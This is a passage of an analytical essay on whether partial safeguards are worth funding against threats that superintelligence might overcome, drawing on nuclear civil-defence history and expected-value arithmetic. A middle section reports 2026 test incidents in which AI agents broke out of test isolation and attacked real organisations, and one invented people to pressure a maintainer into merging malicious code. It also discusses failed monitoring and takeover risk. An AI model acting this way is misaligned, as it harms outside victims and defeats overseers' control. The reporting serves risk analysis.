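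Congressional hearings in 1959 considered an attack that would kill about 49 million Americans. Time's *The Atom Facts of Attack* reported that civil defence officials estimated 12 million fewer deaths, about a quarter of the total, if every family built its own basement shelter. The other 37 million deaths would still be by far the worst disaster in American history, and the estimate assumed that every family would build a shelter when the country had practically none.

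Counting survivors is also of limited use if they cannot feed themselves. In *Economic Recovery*, another RAND paper, Hirshleifer (1965) expected a period of privation but argued that the historical record does not justify pessimism about eventual recovery. Kahn pointed out that the Soviet Union lost a third of its wealth in the Second World War and rebuilt in six years. But the Soviet Union still had undamaged territory and allies who sent supplies, and no modern country has lost nearly all its cities in a day.

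Kahn's better argument was about smaller wars. He later co-founded the Hudson Institute and co-wrote its report *Changing Prospects, Missions and Roles for Civil Defense* (Brown, Gastil and colleagues, 1965), which complained that planners thought too much about a massive surprise attack. It described limited attacks growing out of a crisis as "the easiest and cheapest to prepare against", apparently the least unlikely, and among the most neglected. Supporters of DNA screening make the same complaint about the focus on superintelligence. With no past nuclear wars to count, the report based its ranking of likelihoods on a judgement of how cautious the Soviets were, and such complaints often have a similar weakness. A second weakness was that the Office of Civil Defense paid for the work.

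### The estimate of 800,000 deaths

Supporters of a defence can underestimate how many people an attack would kill, the opposite of the British planners' mistake in 1937. In 1974 the US defense secretary, James Schlesinger, wanted more options for limited nuclear strikes on military targets, and told senators that a Soviet strike of this kind might kill relatively few Americans. After the senators asked for the basis of this claim, his department calculated that a Soviet attack with a one-megaton warhead on each of 1,054 missile silos would kill about 800,000 civilians.

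Drell and von Hippel (1976), in *Limited Nuclear War*, showed how much that figure depended on its assumptions. Sidney Drell had served on the expert panel that reviewed it for Congress. The department had assumed that about 60% of Americans would reach the best shelter in their area, and that people would stay sheltered for 30 days. Drell and von Hippel thought this highly unlikely without a far larger civil defence programme. A 1962 plan, which the government never carried out, had called for 25 staff in every 100-person shelter. The department had also assumed an attack on missile silos that was poorly suited to destroying them.

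When the panel objected, the department redid its calculations assuming somewhat weaker shelter protection and heavier attacks, and reported how many of the missiles each attack would destroy.

| Soviet attack | US deaths | Silo-based missiles destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Two 550-kiloton warheads per silo | 5.6 million | 42% |
| Two 3-megaton warheads per silo | 18.3 million | 80% |
| Two 1-megaton warheads per silo, plus strikes on bomber and submarine bases | 16.3 million | 57% |

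Even the attack that destroyed 80% of the silo-based missiles would leave more than 200 of them, as well as the American submarines at sea. Drell and von Hippel concluded that a strike with few casualties would achieve nothing of military value, while one that did real damage to US forces would kill millions. A decade later, in *Casualties Due to the Blast, Heat, and Radioactive Fallout*, published in an Institute of Medicine volume, Daugherty, Levi and Von Hippel (1986) included more targets and the effects of large fires, and assumed a lower human tolerance for radiation. They estimated that a major attack on US nuclear forces would kill 13 to 34 million people.

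Shelters can be useful despite these criticisms. In the Defense Department's own calculations, halving the protection that shelters gave raised deaths by more than 50%. Drell and von Hippel rejected a policy that relied on shelters people did not have.

An estimate of what a safeguard would save can depend as much on the attack the analyst assumes as on the defence. In a passage that *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010) reproduces, Kahn himself warned against assuming "U.S.-preferred attacks", because a sensible Soviet planner might prefer something else. Anyone weighing such an estimate could ask whether the attacker might also prefer a different attack from the one it assumes.

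### One explosion and a full exchange

Sheltering works best against a single explosion. Brooke Buddemeier of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory modelled a small nuclear bomb, of the kind a terrorist might use, going off in Los Angeles. He looked at people a mile or more away, who would mostly survive the blast but be in danger from fallout. If none of them took shelter, fallout would kill or injure about 285,000. Shelter as flimsy as a car would cut this to 125,000, and a shallow basement would cut it to 45,000. In the middle of a large office building or in an underground garage, hardly anyone would receive a dangerous dose.

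A shallow basement prevents about 84% of these casualties, and most people need only know to go indoors and stay there. It does little for people close to the explosion.

According to Drell and von Hippel, radiation from fallout weakens about sixteenfold for every tenfold increase in time since the explosion. Two days after a single explosion, the radiation rate is about 1% of what it was after one hour. People can then leave for a clean area, and rescuers and hospitals from the rest of the country can help them.

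After a full nuclear exchange there may be no clean area to go to and no outside help. People have to leave their shelters for food and water, much of it contaminated. Daugherty and colleagues calculated that people who stay for two days in a shelter that blocks all radiation, and then go outside for just two hours a day, still receive about a twentieth of the dose they would have had in the open. For this reason they considered it unrealistic to use protection factors of more than 100 (meaning that less than a hundredth of the radiation gets in), as some advocates did.

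They expected an attack of thousands of megatons to kill almost everyone in American cities through blast and burns. Fallout would kill much of the rural population, and starvation and disease would kill most of the rest. For an attack on this scale, the people who said no defence would work were close to right.

### Missile defence and Golden Dome

In 1983 President Reagan started the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defence programme that he hoped would make nuclear missiles obsolete. Daugherty and colleagues estimated how many Americans could die if only about 100 one-megaton warheads got through, roughly 1% of the Soviet arsenal. The toll could exceed 10 million even if the warheads were aimed only at key nuclear forces and command posts, and the highest estimate across their three sets of targets was 56 million. They concluded that even a defence that was 99% effective might not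 prevent a catastrophe.

That conclusion is sound, but it does not make such a defence worthless. If nearly everyone in American cities would otherwise die, a defence that stops 99 warheads in 100 could save more than 100 million people. A less effective defence might save very few. A 90% effective defence would let through 1,000 of 10,000 warheads, or ten for each of the 100 largest urban areas. An attacker with far more warheads than targets can lose most of its warheads and still do nearly the same damage. In the bombing campaign, by contrast, inflicting losses of even a few per cent was worthwhile.

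The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, built to stop a few missiles from a country such as North Korea. If each interceptor has an even chance of hitting its target, which is close to its test record, firing four at a single missile would stop it about 94% of the time. Firing four at each of 11 missiles would use all 44 interceptors, and the chance of stopping every missile would fall to about 49%. Both figures assume that the interceptors fail independently. If one good decoy can fool all four interceptors, firing more of them adds very little.

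In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger system, now named Golden Dome, meant to defend against Russian and Chinese missiles as well. That May he said it would cost $175 billion, would be working in about three years and would have a success rate close to 100%. The plan includes interceptors in orbit that would hit missiles just after launch, before they can release warheads and decoys.

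Independent assessments in 2025 were much less favourable. The US Congressional Budget Office estimated that the space-based interceptors alone would cost $161 billion to $542 billion over 20 years, for a system that could stop only one or two North Korean missiles. A panel of the American Physical Society estimated that countering ten modern North Korean missiles fired in quick succession would take about 16,000 interceptors in orbit. So many are needed because interceptors in low orbit are always moving, and only a few are close enough to any launch site during the few minutes when they could act. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, estimated that different versions of the whole system would cost between $252 billion and $3.6 trillion over 20 years, depending mostly on which threats it had to stop.

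The president's promise looks unachievable on these figures, at least against Russia. Kahn, who wanted more civil defence than almost anyone, also thought missile defence was unlikely to work well against a massive Soviet attack. A defence against one accidental launch or a handful of North Korean missiles is a more reasonable goal, and the existing interceptors may already partly achieve it. Adding space-based interceptors for that purpose would cost about $8 billion a year at the bottom of the Congressional Budget Office's range. That might be worth paying, but only if nothing cheaper would reduce the same risk as much.

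### Whether defence provokes the attacker

A defence can also change what the enemy does. A 1979 report by the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on science, described the disagreement over civil defence and is excerpted in Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War*. Supporters said civil defence strengthened deterrence by making an American threat to retaliate more believable and reducing the Soviet Union's advantage in the damage it could do. Opponents said it would lead people to think of nuclear war as "survivable" rather than "unthinkable", which would make war more likely. OTA agreed that effective measures could save a great many lives, but said it was controversial how well any particular measure would work.

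The opponents had grounds for connecting civil defence with fighting wars. *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence* (Kahn, 1960) distinguished deterring a direct attack on the United States from deterring other extreme provocations, such as an attack on Western Europe. In a published extract, Kahn wanted civil defence and the forces to go with it partly to give his country "a credible capability for initiating a war" if the Soviet Union humiliated it again in a crisis. A Soviet planner who read this had good reason to see American shelters as preparation for an attack.

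There is also evidence of an arms race. When the U.S. Congress held hearings on civil defence in the mid-1970s, the opening statement mentioned growing rumours of a civil defence gap, with the Soviet Union well ahead. Drell and von Hippel found no evidence that the Soviet Union had ever rehearsed its evacuation plans on a large scale, yet Americans were citing those plans as a reason to spend more on their own. Missile defence has had stronger effects. The United States put several warheads on each missile partly to overwhelm Soviet defences, and the Soviet Union then did the same.

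The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences strictly, and the United States left that treaty in 2002. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear torpedo as Russia's answer to American missile defence. A torpedo does not have to get past missile interceptors, so Russia was substituting a different means of attack. In a joint statement in May 2025, Russia and China called the American Golden Dome plan deeply destabilising. Governments have reasons to blame a rival for weapons they wanted anyway, so these statements are weaker evidence than the weapons themselves.

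Kahn replied that doing without defences is also dangerous. A war might start by accident, and shelters would then save lives. He argued that if the United States could not survive a war, nobody would believe its promises to defend its allies, and an aggressor could take what it wanted piece by piece. He also insisted that the country must not look "trigger-happy", because the Soviet Union was most likely to strike if it expected an attack. Brown and colleagues went further and suggested that the two sides might cooperate on civil defence and reach agreements allowing both to have more of it.

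Which side is right probably depends on the defence. A rival worries about losing its ability to retaliate. A shield against thousands of missiles threatens that ability, and a plan to evacuate cities in a crisis might too, but advice to stay indoors after a single terrorist bomb does not. It also depends on cost. In 1985 Paul Nitze, an adviser to Reagan, said that expanding a missile defence should cost less than the extra weapons needed to defeat it, since otherwise the rival would build more weapons. Space-based interceptors seem far from meeting that condition.

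DNA screening hardly raises this problem. When a company checks its customers' orders, governments in other countries don't need more weapons in response. A separate worry is that screening may make people feel safer than they are.

### What carries over to a more intelligent adversary

Britain and Germany had similar scientists and factories, and the British could study each raid and adjust before the next one. A superintelligence would presumably understand the defences better than the defenders did, and would not repeatedly expose itself to them. Brown and colleagues remarked that analysts like to imagine measure and countermeasure staying in balance for several rounds, but that in practice one side is usually far ahead. If that is true of states, it is likely to be even more true of humans facing a superintelligence.

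Partial safeguards might still stop an AI that plans one decisive attack, because it may first have to obtain money, recruit people, order materials and test a weapon. If there are ten such steps, and each carries an independent 5% chance that someone notices and stops the plan, the plan fails about 40% of the time. If a more capable AI makes fewer mistakes and cuts that chance to 0.5% per step, the plan fails only about 5% of the time. The same safeguards are then much less useful, though they may have been very useful against earlier, less capable systems.

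The history of nuclear weapons gives the pessimists more support. Neither superpower found a way to protect its cities from a full attack, even though its opponent was no cleverer. They avoided destruction because deterrence, arms control and, on several occasions, luck prevented the war. This is a reason to put a great deal of effort into preventing a hostile superintelligence, as Yudkowsky and Soares recommend, but lesser defences can still be worth keeping. After one bomb in Los Angeles, for example, going indoors would still save most of the people at risk from fallout.

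Kahn argued in 1960 that lesser defences could matter even if they would not last. He called most of the measures he considered temporary expedients, but said the country would reach the 1970s only if it first got safely through the early 1960s. For a funder worried about superintelligence, the equivalent years are the ones before it arrives, and the argument works only if those years carry serious risks of their own.

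The Blitz does not show that predictions of doom are usually wrong. Two cases are too few to establish an error rate, and these two support different conclusions. The historical record is also biased, because if a claim of no defence had ever been right about a threat to all of humanity, nobody would be alive to count it.

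## Estimating how much risk comes from weaker threats

The adviser's case against the screening grant holds only if nearly all of the risk comes from superintelligence. But human attackers and less capable AI systems are already dangerous, and will remain so until superintelligence arrives. To estimate their share of the total risk, a funder has to assess each threat level separately and estimate how many years it has to do damage.

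### Listing the threat levels

The funder should first decide how bad an event must be to count. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses "catastrophic risk" for widespread harm, such as several million deaths, and treats existential risk as a subset of it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides existential risk into extinction, irreversible collapse, and a permanent loss of human influence over civilisation's future. People could lose that influence and still live in comfort, so a count of deaths would miss this outcome.

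The table below counts any disaster that kills at least a million people, and gives the chance that such a disaster would also be existential. It assumes superintelligence arrives after ten years. All the figures are illustrative, not estimates of the real risk.

| Threat level | Years when it applies | Chance per year | Chance over those years | Typical deaths | Chance that it is existential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
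| Accidents | 1–10 | 0.2% | 2% | 5 million | 0.1% |
| Lone attackers and small groups | 1–10 | 0.3% | 3% | 10 million | 0.5% |
| States | 1–10 | 0.5% | 5% | 50 million | 1% |
| Present AI systems acting without permission | 1–3 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2 million | 0.1% |
| More capable AI, short of superintelligence | 4–10 | 1% | 7% | 100 million | 5% |
| Hostile superintelligence | On arrival | n/a | 10% | Most or all people | 90% |

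If the chance of a disaster is p per year, the chance of at least one in n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n. On these figures, there is about a 16% chance that at least one of the weaker threats causes a disaster before superintelligence arrives. Superintelligence is less likely to cause one, at 10%, but it accounts for about 96% of the existential risk.

Someone who hears only that "the risk from AI is 10%" learns neither of these things, nor the timing of the risk. All of the 16% falls within the next ten years, when a safeguard the funder pays for now could be in place.

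The funder can start from history for accidents and human attackers, but the estimates will still be very uncertain. Even fifty years without a disaster of the chosen size would be compatible with a nearly 6% chance each year, at the usual 95% confidence level. AI systems have hardly any history, and the most useful part of it dates from the summer of 2026.

### What AI systems did in the summer of 2026

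In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, and the agents went outside the test to look for ways to pass it. OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI said the attack did not affect its own customers' data.

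OpenAI invited researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack without any human telling them to.

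The news led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes six runs in which Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three real organisations. In the most serious case, they reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another, malicious software that a model had published ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Other companies may have had similar incidents that nobody has looked for.

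The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, found something similar in late July. Its *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

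AI systems far short of superintelligence have already broken into real companies without being asked to. On the table's scale, the damage was tiny, and nobody is known to have died. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that each step from a failure to a permanent catastrophe needs its own evidence. The incidents are good evidence for the first step, that an AI may exceed its instructions and get past some controls. They provide little evidence about whether the harm would then spread to millions of people.

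### Which safeguards held and which failed

The isolation of OpenAI's test environment failed, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company also missed or failed to act on several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. After an outage in early July, OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible.

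Anthropic's failure was simpler. A misunderstanding between the company and a contractor left the test machines connected to the internet, although the models had been told they were not. Nobody monitored the runs live. AISI had no live monitoring designed for its test either, and its general security system raised the alarm on the fourth day of the activity.

Some ordinary precautions worked. The software maintainer read the code before accepting it. A member of the public who received a suspicious file opened it only in an isolated environment. The public registry that carried the malicious software in Anthropic's case removed it automatically, but only after it had run on those 15 systems. AISI shut down every run within an hour of its alarm. Its test environment also kept the agents away from its other systems, but no agent tried to break out, so the strength of that isolation wasn't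 tested.

AISI admitted that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow", because the outcome depended on human vigilance. A more persuasive agent might have convinced the maintainer, and a superintelligence probably would have.

### How far the test conditions limit the inference

In all three cases the testers had switched off the filters that companies put on their public models, to measure the models' full capabilities. AISI had also deliberately given its agents access to the internet. Many of the tasks were extremely hard. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

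OpenAI later reran the test with the instructions and software that surround its public products. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to attack outside systems fell by more than 99%. This is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the experiments itself, on only one test, and already knew what to look for.

A funder therefore can't turn these incidents into a rate for ordinary use. AISI saw unauthorised actions in about 8% of its runs, while Anthropic found break-ins in about one run in 23,500. The first rate is nearly 2,000 times the second because the models, tasks and internet access differed. AISI's 19 actions also came mostly from one agent pursuing one plan, so they are closer to one independent event than to 19.

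The tests could also understate the danger. A criminal who obtained a model without its filters would be working under roughly the conditions the testers created, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) warns that many other models, including freely available ones, will soon be about as capable. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so testers may miss dangerous abilities.

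A model's beliefs about its situation also matter. Anthropic had told its models they were in a simulation, and one stopped when it realised its target was real. An older model realised the same thing and carried on. Anthropic thinks newer models may behave better, but says three incidents are too few to show this.

In the personal post *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), one of the outside investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last. If that is right, a funder who waits for a reliable incident rate before filling in the table will wait too long. It would be better to enter a wide range now and narrow it as companies publish more.

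### How fast cyber capability is growing

AISI also measures how capable AI systems are at cyberattacks by finding the longest tasks they can complete alone, based on the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which is nearly threefold growth in a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth in a year, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not say whether they marked a new, faster trend.

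The February estimate is for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time with a fixed limit on the text it can process, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). A separate study by the research firm Lyptus used a 50% success rate and tested ten security professionals for comparison. It found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* (2026). The two groups used different methods and both found fast progress, which is more informative than either exact figure.

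Harm may not grow at the same rate. AISI describes its set of tasks as narrow, and defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws. But the trend makes it unwise to assume that the annual chance of an AI-driven disaster will stay the same. The table accounts for this crudely, by moving from present systems to more capable ones after year 3 and raising the annual chance tenfold. A funder could instead review these rows about every six months.

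### How long the period before superintelligence might last

Forecasters' estimates of the time available differ by decades. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* has superintelligence arriving at the end of 2027. The project has since explained that 2027 was its forecasters' most likely single year at publication, and that their median dates were somewhat later. Their forecasts rely heavily on trends like AISI's. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimate that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months.

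*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), reports much later dates. In April and May 2026, FRI asked a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) when they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The experts gave an 80% chance that it would arrive before 2100, so their answers imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

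The two groups were forecasting different things. Superintelligence is a higher bar than FRI's AGI, so the panel would presumably expect it later still. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, AI that can do all the work of the best programmers leads to superintelligence within a year, because it speeds up AI research. Much of the disagreement is about whether AI would speed up research that much. FRI has said that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress, which is a reason to lean towards earlier dates than the panel's. But Bengio and colleagues think progress could plausibly slow, continue or accelerate dramatically between now and 2030.

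The estimate depends more on how long superintelligence takes to arrive than on most of the other figures. Given the annual chances in the table, weaker threats have about a 3% chance of causing a disaster before then if it takes three years, 16% if it takes ten, and 31% if it takes 20. A funder who thinks these three arrival times are equally likely should put the overall chance at about 17%. Protection during those years still has some value if a worse threat follows, though perhaps less than if none did.

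Keeping the three figures separate is better than using only the average, because other risks also depend on how fast AI advances.

### Why biological and takeover risks should share one estimate

*AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better*, a 2026 forum post, explains the most important of these connections. It argues that people do not yet know how to make a pathogen that would kill everyone, but that general scientific progress will eventually teach them. AI speeds up that progress, so it raises the danger even if every AI model refuses to help with weapons. Nobody can advance biology without people also learning the dangerous parts. On this view, the risk goes away only when some AI is powerful enough to shut down dangerous research. The post concludes that AI-aided biological risk is lowest where the risk of AI takeover is highest.

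Slow AI progress raises the risk of pandemics because attackers may have many years between the first AI systems that greatly speed up biology and a superintelligence that could prevent misuse. Fast progress leaves attackers little time, but it raises the risk of AI takeover because researchers also have little time to make superintelligence safe.

Readers of the post objected that defence would speed up too. One pointed to Mythos, saying that even a short head start lets defenders repair every software flaw the model can find. Someone else replied that defence does win in cybersecurity, except against attacks that trick people, but that nobody knows whether it wins in biology, where the signs are not encouraging. Another reader thought governments and companies could steer AI towards monitoring and defence, which might not remove the danger but could gain a lot of time. Slow progress would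 give them more years to do so. The post's starting point is also open to dispute, because some people think a well-funded state could already make such a pathogen.

These objections weaken the claim that slow progress must mean high biological risk, but the two risks are still connected. Suppose, for illustration, that fast progress brings a 2% chance of a biological catastrophe and a 30% chance of takeover, while slow progress brings 20% and 5%. If the two events are independent at a given speed, the chance of at least one is 31% with fast progress and 24% with slow.

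Suppose a funder takes the biological figure from someone who expects slow progress and the takeover figure from someone who expects fast progress. Combining 20% with 30% gives 44%, which is higher than the risk in either case. Ajeya's comparison of AI with biology might contain a milder version of this mistake, because she took most of her biological figure from a colleague who may have expected a different pace. It is safer to fill in the whole table once for fast progress and once for slow, and to weigh the two results only at the end.

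### Mistakes that distort the estimate

People can easily judge a whole threat level by one vivid story. A reader may, for example, judge the risk from AI by how believable the attack in *AI 2027* sounds. If a story has five steps, each 60% likely once the earlier ones have happened, it has only about an 8% chance of coming true. The total risk at that threat level could still be much higher, because there are other routes to the same result. The Hugging Face attack could similarly mislead people by drawing their attention to AI agents and away from laboratory accidents. Funders can guard against this by estimating the total risk for each level before they discuss any scenario, and by allowing for routes that nobody has described.

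Threat levels also overlap. A terrorist who uses an AI model to plan an attack could belong in two rows of the table, so a funder could mistakenly count the attack twice. One workable rule is to classify each attack by who decided to carry it out. This one would then be a human attack with a higher chance of success. Chin avoids fixed categories by describing each risk along several dimensions, including whether anyone intended the harm, how far humans or AI systems caused it, and whether one agent acted or many.

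Wijk and colleagues found that agents working together in July reached milestones that none could have reached alone. A thousand copies of a current system may therefore be closer to the next level than one copy is, and systems may reach that level without anyone releasing a more intelligent model.

The numbers in such a table look more exact than they are. The existential risk from AI systems short of superintelligence is about 0.3% in the table, based on a 1% annual chance of a disaster, a period of seven years and a 5% chance that a disaster is existential. If each of these could be three times too high or too low, the risk could be anywhere between about 0.01% and 7%. At the top of that range, these systems would be nearly as dangerous as the superintelligence in the table. The funder should therefore record a low, a middle and a high figure in each cell, and see whether the decision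 about the grant changes. A figure deserves more research if a threefold shift in it changes the decision, but can be left rough if the decision stays the same after a tenfold shift.

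## Calculating what a partial safeguard is worth

A threat-level table gives a funder a rough estimate of how likely each disaster is. The value of a grant that lowers one of those chances depends partly on what happens later. If screening prevents a deadly pandemic in 2029 and a hostile superintelligence kills everyone in 2034, the screening gave billions of people five more years of life but did nothing for humanity's long-run survival.

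### Surviving two threats

The simplest case has one weaker threat now and one stronger threat later. Let a be the chance that the earlier threat destroys humanity, and b the chance that the later one does if humanity survives the first. People have to survive both, so their chance of long-run survival is

(1 − a)(1 − b).

Lowering a by x raises the chance of escaping both threats by x(1 − b), because anyone who escapes the first threat still faces the second. Halving a from 4% to 2% therefore adds 0.02(1 − b). Lowering b by one percentage point adds 0.01(1 − a), which is 0.96 percentage points when a is 4%.

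| b | Long-run survival before any grant | Points added by halving a from 4% to 2% | Points added by cutting b by one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 90.2% | 1.88 | 0.96 |
| 60% | 38.4% | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 0.96% | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.96 |

As far as long-run survival goes, the adviser is right if b is 100% and very nearly right if it is 99%. At 60%, the later threat is still more likely than not to destroy everyone, but the safeguard is worth about 43% as much as it is when b is 6%. Someone who concludes that "screening is pointless" because "a superintelligence would probably win" is treating 60% as if it were 100%.

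The funder also has to compare the safeguard with work on the later threat. Taking one percentage point off b is worth as much as taking (1 − a)/(1 − b) points off a. That is about 1 point when b is 6%, 2.4 points when b is 60%, and 96 points when b is 99%, though a is only 4%. If halving a costs the same as taking one point off b, halving a is better when b is below 52%, and cutting b is better when b is higher. Above 76%, taking one point off b is better even than removing the earlier threat entirely.

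This gives the adviser a reasonable argument. When b is 99%, a campaign against superintelligence has to lower b by only about a fiftieth of a percentage point to match a safeguard that halves a. But b may be that high because hardly anything people do affects it. If so, lowering it by even that much could cost more than the safeguard.

### The people alive in the meantime

Cutting a from 4% to 2% also spares an average of 160 million of the 8 billion people now alive from dying in the earlier disaster. That number is the same in every row of the table. If the later threat arrives five years after the earlier one, the safeguard adds an expected 800 million years of life even when b is 100%.

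*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) uses a benchmark of about $100 per year of life saved, based on the charity evaluator GiveWell's estimates for the best global health programmes. By that standard, halving the risk of human extinction from a pandemic would be worth up to $80 billion to someone certain that everybody would die five years later. No ordinary grant will halve the risk, but one that achieved a thousandth of that reduction would still be worth up to $80 million.

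These figures leave out pandemics that kill millions of people but don't cause extinction. Such pandemics are much more likely than extinction, and preventing them may well be the larger part of the benefit of a safeguard such as screening. The adviser can reply that a health programme would save more years of life for the same money. If that is true, the funder should pay for the health programme, but the reason would be its cost-effectiveness, which has little to do with superintelligence.

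### Whether the threat arises and what it does then

The chance b that the later threat destroys humanity is h × k, where h is the chance that a hostile superintelligence arises and k is the chance that it would then destroy humanity. The adviser's claim that nothing would stop a superintelligence is about k. Even if k is 100%, b is only 60% when h is 60%. Lesser safeguards then keep a good deal of their long-run value, because the threat they couldn't stop may never arise.

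A safeguard that doesn't affect k may still change h. Suppose screening halves a and also gains time that lets researchers lower h from 60% to 59%. If k is 100%, long-run survival rises from 38.4% to 40.2%. That gain of about 1.8 points is more than twice the 0.8 points from halving a alone.

A full point off h is a lot to expect from screening. Screening would have to block a route that an early AI system would otherwise have used, the delay would have to come before superintelligence, and researchers would have to make good use of it. If there is a 5% chance that screening gains a year, and a year of work lowers h by two points, then screening lowers h by 0.1 points on average and adds 0.096 points to the chance of survival. That gain is small compared with what screening adds by halving a when h is 60%, but almost five times as large when h is 99%. For a very pessimistic funder, the long-run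 case for screening therefore depends mostly on the time it might gain.

By the same arithmetic, harmful side effects are more serious. If the safeguard made governments complacent and raised h from 60% to 61%, the loss would slightly exceed the gain from halving a. If h started at 99%, a rise of 0.02 percentage points would cancel the gain.

Delay also adds risk. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which the research organisation Forethought published as a rough note, points out that the years before superintelligence may carry unusually high risks of engineered pandemics and war between great powers. If a is 4% over ten years, an eleventh year adds about 0.4 points to it. With b at 60%, that lowers the chance of long-run survival by 0.16 points, so the extra year has to lower h by about 0.17 points to be worth having. Competent researchers could probably manage that,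 but a year without useful work would make long-run survival less likely.

### Three layers of defence against one threat

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), split up every extinction risk in a similar way. They follow a threat through prevention, response and resilience, and write the chance that it causes extinction as

p = c × g × e.

Here c is the chance that the threat gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe. The chance that such a catastrophe gets past the response and becomes global is g, and the chance that a global catastrophe overcomes resilience and leads to extinction is e.

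Halving c, g or e halves p, so they advise funders to ask which of the three they can halve the most times. Suppose an engineered pandemic has a c of 10%, a g of 20% and an e of 2%, which makes p 0.04%. Better protective equipment might cut g from 20% to 10%, which is one halving and brings p down to 0.02%. Stocked refuges might cut e from 2% to 0.5%, which is two halvings and brings p down to 0.01%. The refuges reduce p more, even though they cut e by only 1.5 percentage points and the equipment cuts g by ten.

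A funder who cares about deaths as well as extinction would weigh these safeguards differently. Refuges save the species by keeping a few people alive, but they do nothing for the billions who die outside them. Screening and protective equipment could prevent many of those deaths. The halving rule is therefore a good guide only to extinction risk, and not to other outcomes a funder might value.

A probability close to 100% is usually hard to halve, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that money should go elsewhere when that is so. In their example, an asteroid big enough to cause a catastrophe will almost certainly cause a global one, and nobody can do much about that after the impact. They say people "shouldn't invest resources into futile responses" and should strengthen prevention and resilience instead. Searching for asteroids and deflecting them would lower c, and securing food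 supplies that would outlast the dust and darkness would lower e.

So a paper that argues for defence in depth accepts a limited version of the argument for neglect. A funder should neglect a layer that is hopeless against a given threat, but a hopeless layer is no reason to give up on the others. If a superintelligence would defeat any response and any attempt at resilience, g and e are both close to 100% and p is almost equal to c. The money for that threat should then go to prevention, as Yudkowsky and Soares recommend.

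Cotton-Barratt and colleagues include a rogue AI among their examples, and they expect resilience to fail against it because an AI that is deliberately trying to reach everyone can anticipate where people will hide. A pandemic, by contrast, may never reach a submarine crew or an isolated island. Refuges might therefore be several times more useful against a pathogen than against the AI that released it.

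The halving rule applies to the layers of defence against one threat, and it can mislead a funder who uses it to choose between threats. A threat must get through every layer to destroy humanity, but only one threat has to succeed. If one threat has a 4% chance of destroying humanity and another has a 60% chance, halving the first risk adds 0.8 percentage points to the chance of long-run survival, while halving the second adds 28.8. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say they leave open the choice between risks. They also leave out interactions between layers, which can help or harm. For example, travel restrictions in a pandemic might slow research on a treatment.

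They do describe one connection between threats that the survival formula misses. A global catastrophe that most people survive can still weaken the defences against the next one, so two disasters close together might cause an extinction that neither would cause alone. Suppose there is a 16% chance of a major disaster before superintelligence arrives, and b is 65% after such a disaster instead of 60%. Halving the chance of the disaster then raises long-run survival by about 0.4 percentage points (8% × 5%). That is half the gain from halving a, and it comes from preventing disasters that would not destroy humanity by themselves.

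A disaster that wrecked the economy could also have the opposite effect, because it might delay superintelligence by decades. Counting on this would be reckless. Forethought suggests that the survivors of a catastrophe that killed billions might be less democratic and less cooperative, which would make them worse at handling AI when it arrived.

### Thorstad's objection to counting on an enormous future

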